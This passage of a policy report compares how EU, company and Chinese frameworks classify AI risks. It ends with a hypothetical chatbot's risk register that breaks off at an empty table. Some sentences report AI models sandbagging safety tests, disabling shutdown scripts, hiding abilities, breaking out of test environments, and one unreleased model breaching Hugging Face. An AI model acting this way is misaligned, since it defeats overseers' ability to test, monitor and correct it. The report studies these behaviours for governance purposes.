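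Strong suspicion of a link between the chatbot and the harm is enough to require a report. A developer that had decided emotional dependence was not a systemic risk could therefore still have to report that a user had become seriously ill after months of using its chatbot. It would also have to consider the case when it next compiled its list of candidate risks, so it could correct a bad decision made at the identification stage. But it could do so only after someone had been hurt and it had found out.

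### From six risks to four

The first draft of the Code appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). A third followed in March 2025 and the final version on 10 July. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The experts received 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second.

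DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, listed six systemic risks in the first draft. The final version has four.

| First draft, November 2024 | Final version, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Compulsory |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Compulsory, with a narrower definition |
| Automated AI research and development | No longer separate; partly covered by loss of control |
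| Large-scale discrimination | A candidate that the developer must consider but may reject |

The Code no longer treats automated AI research as a separate systemic risk, but still covers it elsewhere. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, and its definition of loss of control mentions models that create or improve AI on their own. A developer whose model speeds up its human researchers but stays under human control might not have to treat that speedup as a systemic risk.

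The definition of manipulation became narrower between the first draft and the final Code. According to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first draft included large-scale misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The final definition requires a "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do. A chatbot that misinforms millions of voters by mistake would have fitted the first definition but probably doesn't fit the final one. However, false content is still among the examples that developers must draw on.

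The treatment of discrimination changed the most. In November 2024, discrimination was one of the categories developers were supposed to align their assessments with. Now developers must put it through the same tests as emotional dependence, and those that read "specific to high-impact capabilities" strictly can drop it.

### Is four too few?

The best argument for a short list is that Parliament and the member states defined systemic risk in the Act by reference to the most advanced models, and a voluntary code can't change that definition. A program that sorts job applications can discriminate against women without using a frontier model. If the Code required the 5 to 15 companies it was written for to assess the risk of discrimination, employers could still use biased tools from other companies.

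Proportionality supports the same conclusion. The Act requires measures to be proportionate to the risks, which the third draft interpreted as suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome. Each compulsory risk requires scenarios, expert testing, measurable tiers and often outside evaluators. Keeping all six risks compulsory would have increased the number of these assessments by half. That burden may be justified for a biological weapon, where one failure could kill a great many people, but it is less clearly the right way to deal with a biased hiring tool.

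Supporters of the short list can add that other rules cover what it omits, but this argument is weaker until all of those rules apply. The Act bans some manipulative systems and some that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Since December 2026, it has also banned apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains that systems that sort CVs or decide who gets a loan count as high-risk, and their makers will have duties of their own. But 高 reports that lawmakers have postponed the rules for such systems until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028.

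The case against the short list begins with the same definition. The Act names fundamental rights as one of five areas of harm, alongside public health and safety, yet none of the four compulsory risks is mainly about discrimination or privacy. The definition of manipulation mentions exploiting people's protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion, but only in attempts to influence them, so it doesn't cover a model that simply gives worse answers to one ethnic group.

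The compulsory list also doesn't fit the frontier test well. Chatbots that are now far behind the frontier changed people's opinions in experiments, so manipulation is not unique to the newest models. There is little evidence of manipulation outside experiments, whereas researchers have measured biased outputs many times. Defenders of the list could answer that manipulation may become much more dangerous as models improve, and that it is harder to say the same of discrimination. That is plausible, but it relies on the looser reading of "specific to". A developer that accepts the looser reading for manipulation should not use the strict one to dismiss all other threats.

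How much the omission matters depends on whether developers choose to assess the omitted risks anyway. CSET cites a review from before the duties took effect, in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological terrorism and cyberterrorism. Companies that skipped the best-known risks seem unlikely to undertake a long study of discrimination voluntarily. The law may have changed their habits since then, but outsiders will struggle to tell because developers need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports. Even summaries are required only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the market and publication is necessary to assess or reduce that risk.

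The four risks are a reasonable minimum, given the definition the Code had to use. The greater weakness is that a developer can reject every other candidate risk without telling the public which ones it considered or why it rejected them. Publishing the rejected candidates, with a sentence or two of reasoning for each, should be required and would take developers little work. Groups that study discrimination or mental health could then challenge a poor decision before the model had millions of users.

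## Company safety frameworks: threats tied to capability thresholds

Before EU law required developers to identify threats, some were already writing their own rules for doing so. In 2023, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy.

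The idea began as an if-then rule. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR, explains that a company would declare it unsafe to train a model with a certain ability unless certain safeguards were in place. The company would then have a strong reason to prepare those safeguards. A threat without a threshold doesn't set off this process, so the process covers only the threats each company chooses.

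### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has the most explicit rule for choosing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks an ability closely if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** Tests of the ability can show how close the harm is.
- **Severe:** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
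- **Net new:** Nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI's three "Tracked Categories" meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI also has five "Research Categories" for abilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. One is sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently in safety tests than in real use.

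Here is how OpenAI gets from a threat to a safeguard for biological weapons:

1. **Threat:** A terrorist with basic technical training makes a known biological weapon.
2. **Threshold:** The model gives such a person meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI calls this level "High".
3. **Test:** Automated tests cover each stage of making the weapon, using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI can add slower studies, such as laboratory experiments.
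4. **Safeguard:** Before releasing the model, OpenAI must protect it against misuse and theft.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leaders make the decision.

The next level, "Critical", covers abilities that create a new kind of threat. Models at this level must have safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was on 1 September. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

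By then, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs. This adds roughly 20% to the computing required and is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

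OpenAI also said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, so the five criteria may change. In late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage: research, use by staff and public release. It is less clear who does the assessments, because the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

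### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic track

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out in April 2026. Google considers a wide range of risks, drawing on its own taxonomies, its staff's expertise and outside research, and keeps those that could be significant or severe. It then identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. Google has also added "tracked capability levels" for some significant but less than severe risks.

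Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most", such as threats to humanity's existence. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic's website still listed it as current on 2 December. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no fixed list of criteria for choosing threats, but every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report in which it must state the criteria it used.

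| Threat | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Critical and tracked levels | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Same levels as above | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Critical level | No threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Two critical levels | Threshold |
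| AI that undermines human control | Research Categories | Tracked level | Threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | In neither category | Exploratory critical level | No threshold |

A threat with "no threshold" may still have safeguards. For example, Anthropic has restricted what its strongest models will do for hackers, although none of its four thresholds covers cyberattacks.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a chapter on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The chapter divides the case for safety into eight claims. One is "Threat modeling is sufficient", so Anthropic has to defend its account of how the harm could arise as well as its test results.

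### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" by talking to people in particular high-stakes situations, and if this results in additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

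Google's threshold would not cover a chatbot that changed people's opinions but not their behaviour, or one that persuaded millions of people to buy an inferior shampoo. Nor would it cover a scammer who used a chatbot to defraud forty lonely people, because the harm would be serious but not on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

Google DeepMind (2026) tests chatbot manipulation on human participants. Researchers record each person's attitude to a subject, then randomly assign people to one of three groups: no AI, a chatbot with "explicit steering" or a chatbot with "non-explicit steering". Afterwards they measure the attitude again and check whether people act on it. They want to know how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily the model resorts to it (propensity).

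This is a better test than most persuasion experiments because it measures behaviour, while they measure only opinions. But no experiment can include severe harm, so Google has to extrapolate from a few participants to everyone a manipulator might reach. The threshold is supposed to describe what a model can do, but applying it requires guessing who will use the model and on how many people.

Google also sets an "alert threshold", which should warn it that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model triggers the alert, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, Google develops safeguards, such as monitoring conversations and verifying users' identities, and tests whether people can get around them. It also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An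 internal governance body must accept the argument before Google releases the model to the public.

For manipulation, Google also recommends protecting the model's weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It doesn't recommend anything stricter because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

A model that reaches the threshold can still be released. Google may treat a rival's equally capable model with weaker safeguards as a reason to release its own, since another such model would add little risk. This makes sense for one company, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards in response to a rival, but only if it says so publicly and remains more protective than the rival.

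### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI included persuasion as a tracked category in the first version of its framework, in December 2023, and removed it in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the removal in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under the headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

OpenAI's own, narrower explanation was that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which cover only severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as records of where content comes from. The company continued to prohibit the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and to investigate influence operations.

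OpenAI did not go through the five criteria one by one. The table shows how they seem to apply to mass manipulation and to over-reliance, which has never been a tracked category.

| Criterion | Mass manipulation | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, for example by swinging an election | Yes, for example through wrong medical advice |
| Measurable | Partly, since tests measure persuasion better than harm | Partly, since tests can't easily follow users for months |
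| Severe | Only in extreme cases | Perhaps, if many small harms count together |
| Net new | Disputed: propaganda is old, but cheap personal conversations aren't | Disputed: people already trusted other machines too much |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually not, though an election is hard to rerun | Usually not, since it tends to build up slowly |

The severity criterion is hard to meet. If a chatbot talked people into bad investments that cost them $5,000 each, 20 million people would have to lose money for the damage to reach $100 billion, which is still short of "hundreds of billions". Over-reliance could hurt more people than a cyberattack and still not qualify as severe, because the harm comes to one user at a time.

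In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument unpersuasive. The old framework had a Critical level for persuasion, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. Mowshowitz argued that no society-level response could deal with such a model, even with advance warning, and that a company should start tracking a risk long before it becomes a problem.

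The last point is the strongest, because OpenAI had Research Categories for abilities that don't yet meet the criteria. It moved nuclear weapons into this group in the same update and could have done the same with persuasion. Some of the concern about persuasion remains in the Research Category for long-range autonomy, which mentions models that deceive people during a cyberattack.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), explaining how it meets legal requirements. These include the EU's Code, which requires companies to cover harmful manipulation, so manipulation is back on OpenAI's list of threats, beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The framework also sets a much lower bar for severity, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The losses of 200,000 victims of the investment chatbot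 would meet that bar if they counted as a single incident.

But the document has three capability tiers for each of the other three risks and none for manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four, although the document is only a public summary and OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail. OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand.

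This argument is partly right, because an influence operation needs fake accounts and an audience, and testing the model reveals neither. However, monitoring starts only once people can use the model, and it misses whatever happens on other services. Google's experiments show that testing before release is possible, so OpenAI seems to have little reason not to test as well as monitor.

### Where fraud, misinformation and over-reliance go

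The companies address most everyday threats outside these frameworks. Anthropic refers readers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google refers them to its wider responsibility and safety practices. OpenAI also has a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

| Threat | Main place | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Usage policy | Ban the account, as the companies' misuse reports describe |
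| Misinformation by mistake | Accuracy tests in system cards | Retrain the model |
| Over-reliance | Behaviour rules and system cards | Change how the model responds |

A usage policy sets rules for customers, while behaviour rules are the developer's own instructions for training the model. A system card is a document published with a new model that describes its risks and test results. Claude's wrong dose of meropenem would belong in the accuracy tests. A bad result there might embarrass the company, but it doesn't trigger the formal process for models that reach a capability threshold, so the company can still release the model without writing a safety case.

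System cards are still useful lists of threats, and they show how a company's idea of a threat changes. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, covered twelve areas of risk, including hallucinations, privacy, cybersecurity, economic impacts and over-reliance. OpenAI described over-reliance as excessive trust that leads people to miss a model's mistakes, and expected the problem to grow as models improved and mistakes became harder to notice. It had trained GPT-4 to be more cautious about its answers, but early studies suggested that this could increase over-reliance, because people came to trust a model that seemed careful.

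The August 2024 card for GPT-4o added a concern that OpenAI called emotional reliance. Some early testers had talked to the model as if they had a bond with it, with remarks such as "This is our last day together". OpenAI said this needed more study.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, and said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. The tests use difficult conversations and check whether the model encourages an exclusive attachment that harms the user's relationships or wellbeing. An updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

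This is a real improvement in the model's behaviour, but OpenAI chose the conversations and defined the acceptable answers. The score doesn't measure whether users became less dependent. The test also covers only part of what OpenAI worried about in 2023. A junior doctor can copy a dose from a chatbot without being emotionally attached to it, so a model could score 100% without making that doctor any more likely to notice a mistake.

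### Capabilities and circumstances

Critics object that these frameworks focus on what a model can do and neglect the setting in which it is used, a gap that Ziosi and colleagues also found. Google considers affordances when it identifies risks and the scope of a release when it assesses safeguards. But it assesses those safeguards only for models that have reached a threshold. Under its framework, Google deems any other model acceptable, however many people use it and however vulnerable those users are.

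Defenders can reply that a company can measure a model's abilities before release but can only guess how people will use it. Waiting for evidence from users would mean waiting for someone to get hurt. The Astra case supports them, because OpenAI found evidence of a dangerous ability, paused work on the model and strengthened its safeguards before release.

Thresholds are often hard to measure, which weakens the reply. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google also acknowledges that some of its analysis is subjective. The break-in at Hugging Face shows what can happen when a company underestimates a model and bases its safeguards on that estimate.

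Outsiders can rarely check these judgments. The independent assessment *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the new version better overall but still reliant on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed Anthropic's Risk Reports but noted that they largely depend on self-reporting. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, which made the framework less of a commitment.

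Capability thresholds work best where lack of ability is the main obstacle to harm. Few people know how to make a biological weapon, so a model that can teach this greatly increases the danger, even if it has only a thousand users. The harm from over-reliance depends more on the number of users and their circumstances than on what the model can do.

Thresholds can also be based on factors other than capability. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, listed in a table column headed "Capability or usage threshold", depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access it has to sensitive assets. A company could similarly require a review of over-reliance when a chatbot reaches 10 million weekly users, gains a memory of past conversations or goes on sale to schools. The company would know before launch about a new memory feature or a plan to sell to schools, and it can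 count users far more easily than it can measure whether a model could change beliefs on a severe scale.

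## China's framework and the World Internet Conference report: sorting by origin, impact and urgency

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) already takes the number of users into account, grading a risk by the setting in which people use an AI system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, is a Chinese standards body that works on the framework under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC's data and technology centre helped to draft the latest version, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

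The framework is voluntary. But Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products.

TC260 sorts threats by origin. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a report that sorts threats by the damage they do and then by how soon someone has to act.

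### Three versions in three years

TC260 has released a version every September since 2024, during China's National Cybersecurity Week.

| Version | Released | Categories of risk | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Inherent; application | Technical measures for each group of risks; advice for developers, providers and users |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Inherent; application; derivative | Five risk levels; advice for each stage of a system's life |
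| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | The same three | Entries on AI agents and robots; an appendix on managing agent risks |

The three current categories work as follows:

- **Inherent risks** come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Hallucinations and biased training data belong here.
- **Application risks** arise when people put AI to use, whether they make mistakes or mean harm.
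- **Derivative risks** are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to AI that escapes human control.

These categories divide the threats differently from malfunction, misuse and systemic risk, despite the resemblance. A hacker who uses an agent to attack a company and an agent that misunderstands an honest instruction are both application risks, whereas the three questions about cause would separate them. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction. TC260 classifies it as a derivative risk but lists a model that refuses to shut down under inherent risks, so a reader interested in loss of control has to check both categories.

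TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has two categories of risk. It identifies risks from "two perspectives: the technology itself and its application", and its chapter on classification has one section for each. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists a third category for version 1.0, derivative risks, such as job losses, data centres' use of electricity and students losing their creativity. Wen dates derivative risks to version 2.0, as does SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards.

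Geopolitechs probably attributed the later category to the earlier text by mistake. Version 1.0 already listed some of the same material, changing views of employment and uncontrollable AI, as "ethical risks" within the application category. Its classification doesn't mention data centres' electricity.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the ways the framework's coverage of risks had evolved by version 2.0. Version 1.0 already had an entry on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so version 2.0 at most expanded the coverage of this risk.

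### Risk levels and agents

Version 2.0 introduced five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A chatbot that recommends drug doses should get a higher grade than one that suggests recipes, even if both run on the same model, because the setting is more dangerous. The medical chatbot's grade could also rise as more hospitals adopt it, whereas under the company frameworks the model's abilities would have to change before the model reached a threshold. SESEC expected the levels to lead to new national and industry standards, and TC260 was already inviting experts to help write a standard for grading AI applications.

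In version 3.0, TC260 responds to the spread of agents by listing four kinds of agent risk. The table applies them to a version of the hospital app that can also enter orders in the hospital's computer system.

| Kind of risk | What could go wrong in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | The agent uses a senior doctor's login to change a prescription it should only be able to read |
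| Reasoning and planning | A doctor asks it to prepare an order, and it submits the order |
| Tool use | Someone has planted false doses in the drug database it consults |
| Memory | It remembers the child's weight from last year and calculates the dose from that |

This list helps the app's team more than a single entry for "agents" would, because each risk suggests a different safeguard. The hospital could restrict the login, require a doctor's approval before the agent submits anything, protect the database and make the agent ask for the child's current weight.

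The framework also has a nine-page appendix on managing agent risks, but it classes some of the most worrying behaviour as a risk of the model. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of a test environment into real systems. An engineer who read only the entries on agents would miss these reports, even though a model usually needs an agent's tools to do such things.

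### From a listed risk to a measure

The matching section numbers in version 1.0 make it easy to go from a risk to the technical measures against it. Section 3.2.2 covers "real-world risks" from the use of AI, and section 4.2.2 gives the measures.

Section 3.2.2 lists the risk that hallucinations and wrong decisions could threaten people's safety in fields such as "smart diagnosis and treatment". The wrong dose of meropenem fits this risk well. The matching measure is to limit a service to its users' actual setting, remove features that people might abuse, and stop the system from providing anything beyond its preset scope. The hospital app's maker could therefore restrict the app to drugs that the ward uses and have it refuse to calculate doses for children with kidney failure. A second measure, in section 4.2.2, is to trace the end use of AI systems, but it concerns dangers such as weapons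 and would not have helped the child.

The section numbers match measures to groups of risks, not to single risks, which causes a problem when the dose also counts as an inherent risk. "Unreliable output" is in section 3.1.1, with other weaknesses of models and algorithms. The matching measures in section 4.1.1 are to make AI easier to explain and to follow secure development standards, and neither directly requires a correct answer. The measure to detect untruthful and inaccurate outputs is in section 4.2.3, which deals with "cognitive risks" such as propaganda. As with NIST's tags, a team that relied on the section numbers would miss one of the most relevant measures.

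Version 3.0 arranges its technical measures under the same three headings as the risks, but it arranges its governance measures by type of action, so they are not paired with risks. One type is the regulatory sandbox, a trial that a regulator supervises under controlled conditions. The hospital app could go through such a trial on a single ward, but the team would have to work out for itself that a sandbox suits the risk of a wrong dose better than the risk of phishing emails.

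*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from China's national radio (央广网), describes who should do what. Government departments concentrate on rules, standards and monitoring. Companies have the main responsibility and should build safety into every step from design to retirement. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

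Some of this has not been achieved yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the broadcaster that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

### Separate rules for human-like services

In version 3.0, TC260 mentions emotional dependence in an entry on embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots and other machines. The entry warns that human-like design in companionship and care can lead people to mistake what they are dealing with, become dependent or be manipulated. People can also become attached to a chatbot without a body, but chatbot makers could easily overlook the warning because it appears in an entry about robots.

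In April 2026, five months before version 3.0 came out, the CAC and other agencies issued separate rules for services that imitate human interaction, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services*. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists these measures beside China's rules on generative AI, agents and the labelling of AI-made content.

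Here the category is a type of service. A rule about human-like services requires a developer to determine whether its chatbot behaves like a person, however advanced the model is. This avoids the long dispute that can arise under the EU's Code over whether emotional dependence is specific to the most advanced models.

A companion app is easy to classify, but a general-purpose chatbot is harder because the same one might correct a spreadsheet and comfort a widower. If the regulator went by what a company advertises, it could miss much of the emotional use. If it went by what users do, almost any chatbot might count. Sorting by human-like behaviour also misses threats that don't depend on it, such as a student copying answers from a chatbot with no personality.

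### Five areas of impact

The World Internet Conference report was led by Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud and from foreign organisations including SaferAI and the British Standards Institution, but the writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference. The report leaves out military AI and presents its conclusions as the writers' own, not as any country's position.

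The World Internet Conference report compares existing schemes, including TC260's, NIST's and MIT's, and sorts threats by impact. It then assesses the evidence and severity for each of five areas.

| Area | One of the examples | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Criminals imitate senior American officials' voices | Strong for fraud and cyberattacks | Substantial harm already |
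| Information integrity | A fake video shows an Irish presidential candidate withdrawing | False content keeps spreading, and detection is unreliable | Substantial harm already, with growing reach |
| Critical systems | Many banks depend on a few AI suppliers | More high-risk uses, with rising risks of failure and over-reliance | Growing harm, potentially significant |
| Social cognition and structure | Students do worse after practising with AI | Effects on work, education and thinking are still emerging | Limited harm now, accumulating over time |
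| Catastrophic and existential risks | Models break out of test environments | Mostly capability tests and expert judgment | Some harm emerging, with potentially severe consequences |

The scheme does not sort purely by impact, because "misuse and crime" names a cause. Whoever made the Irish video presumably meant to deceive voters, which makes it misuse, but the report puts it under information integrity because it damaged public debate. The report says that one incident often involves several areas, and recommends looking for the main impact.

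Over-reliance also appears twice, under critical systems as "excessive reliance", which would cover a doctor trusting a chatbot's wrong dose, and under social cognition as emotional dependence and weaker independent judgment. This division is sensible because a hospital can require a second check immediately, while a generation's lost skills would take longer to restore.

The ratings are verbal descriptions that sometimes mix different things. For misuse, the severity entry includes a rapid rise in the number of incidents, which measures frequency. The text uses the OECD's news-based counts and warns that more records do not prove more incidents, but the table still treats rapid growth as part of the evidence for severity.

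The evidence on slow harms is weaker. In a Bank of Korea study, employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of those jobs, and employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. AI replacing junior staff would produce this pattern, but changes in hiring practices could also contribute, and the study can't isolate the effect of AI.

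### Four responses

Threats within the same area can differ greatly, so the area doesn't determine the response. The World Internet Conference report therefore assesses each situation by its urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it can spread and how much time remains to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether anyone could reverse it.

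| | Consequences are local | Consequences are widespread |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Rapid response: report cases, coordinate between platforms and warn potential victims | Safeguards before release: test for dangers, restrict or delay use, and keep a way to shut the system down |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management: check quality, review answers and collect complaints | Long-term monitoring: follow the effects on different groups and adjust how people use AI |

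Unlike a single scale of risk levels, the grid shows how urgent a threat is as well as how severe. Fraud and the gradual loss of skills might both count as "major", but fraud requires action today, while skill loss has to be measured over years.

Most **chatbot-enabled fraud** would fall under rapid response. Scammers can reuse a successful message within hours, and each case usually harms one person or company. If a bank noticed that several customers had received similar messages from a fake relative, it could alert other banks and the company whose chatbot wrote the messages. Testing the model before release would help less, because a request to write an affectionate email looks harmless.

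The placement depends on what counts as one incident. If a scammer used a chatbot to take $200 from each of 50,000 people, $10 million in total, the harm would be local if each theft were counted separately. The whole campaign, however, might count as widespread harm that calls for stronger safeguards before release. The criteria for rapid response refer to "an individual incident", which favours counting each theft separately, but they don't specify where one incident ends.

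**Gradual over-reliance** fits long-term monitoring, since the harm accumulates slowly and could affect a large share of the population. The report recommends comparing effects across groups, occupations and settings as use expands, and changing training or teaching in response. A school system could test pupils without AI every term, and switch to a tutor that gives hints if their results fell. It would need to start testing before most pupils used chatbots to have a baseline.

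Over-reliance that leads to a wrong dose is much harder to place. The infusion could start within minutes, so the case is urgent. The consequences are local because only one child is in danger, but her death would be irreversible. Reach and reversibility point to different columns, and the report gives no rule for combining them. If a thousand hospitals planned to use the app, the harm could be both widespread and irreversible, so the app's maker should test it before release. It would be odd to test less for the first hospital, so the team should probably put any irreversible injury in the right-hand column.

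By design, the grid has no numerical cut-offs for either dimension. This lets people use it where data are scarce, but two careful analysts could place the same threat differently, and neither could prove the other wrong. A company that wanted to avoid expensive tests could describe its chatbot's harms as local.

A threat's placement can also change, so one under routine management needs to be reassessed if use expands substantially, the system enters a high-impact setting or similar incidents accumulate. A company could set its own numerical thresholds for these triggers, for instance by reviewing the hospital app each time ten more hospitals start using it.

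### How ready 24 countries are

The report also assesses whether countries have the arrangements that these responses require. It rates 24 countries, including the United States, China, Egypt and Ethiopia, on 22 indicators in six groups. Unlike the grid, this assessment has explicit criteria. Researchers used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, then used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers for each indicator. The top two tiers, S and A, count as "relatively stable arrangements".

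| Indicator, in plain words | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Detecting and monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Controlling agents' permissions and tracing responsibility | About one-third |
| Warning other countries and holding joint exercises | Under 30% |
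| Reporting incidents and near misses | About one-quarter |
| Defining who is responsible for what | About one-quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About one-fifth |

The weakest of the six groups are technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. These weaknesses make it harder to respond quickly to fraud. Many countries can detect signs of a new scam, but far fewer have a stable system for reporting cases or warning their neighbours.

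The assessment is less informative about over-reliance. The report links this area to indicators on responsibility, public participation and knowledge sharing. The questions for these indicators cover topics such as AI literacy programmes and complaint channels, but not whether a country measures how chatbots affect pupils' learning or adults' independence. A country could do well on all of them without doing the long-term monitoring recommended in the grid.

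The label "relatively stable" can also be too favorable. On the laws indicator, a country reaches Tier A if it has at least one of six kinds of legislation or rules and its authorities have taken some action on a specific AI product. A bill still before the legislature counts as legislation, and a single regulatory meeting counts as action. More than half of the countries reached the top two tiers on this indicator, but fewer may have a law in force that would protect a chatbot's users.

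Other rules make countries look less prepared. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a government that runs its emergency exercises in secret gets no credit for them. General laws on cybersecurity and data protection don't count unless they mention AI, even though they may serve a fraud victim just as well.

The assessment does not rank the countries or extend its results to the rest of the world. The 24 countries were chosen partly because public information about them was available. Only three are in the lower-income group, so one country's result can change that group's percentages a great deal. The facts about laws, institutions and standards date from 31 August 2026, two weeks before TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, so the assessment of China does not cover that version.

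## One chatbot sorted by every scheme

Suppose a start-up launches Wren, a chatbot for adults. Wren runs on a large developer's model, which the start-up pays to use and has trained a little further. It answers questions on any subject, searches the web, writes and runs code, and remembers earlier conversations. Ten million people use it each week, most for free and some through a paid version without limits. The start-up wants a risk register with six threats and wants to know how the existing classifications would sort them.

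### Six entries

| Threat | Source | Event | Consequence | Actor best placed to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
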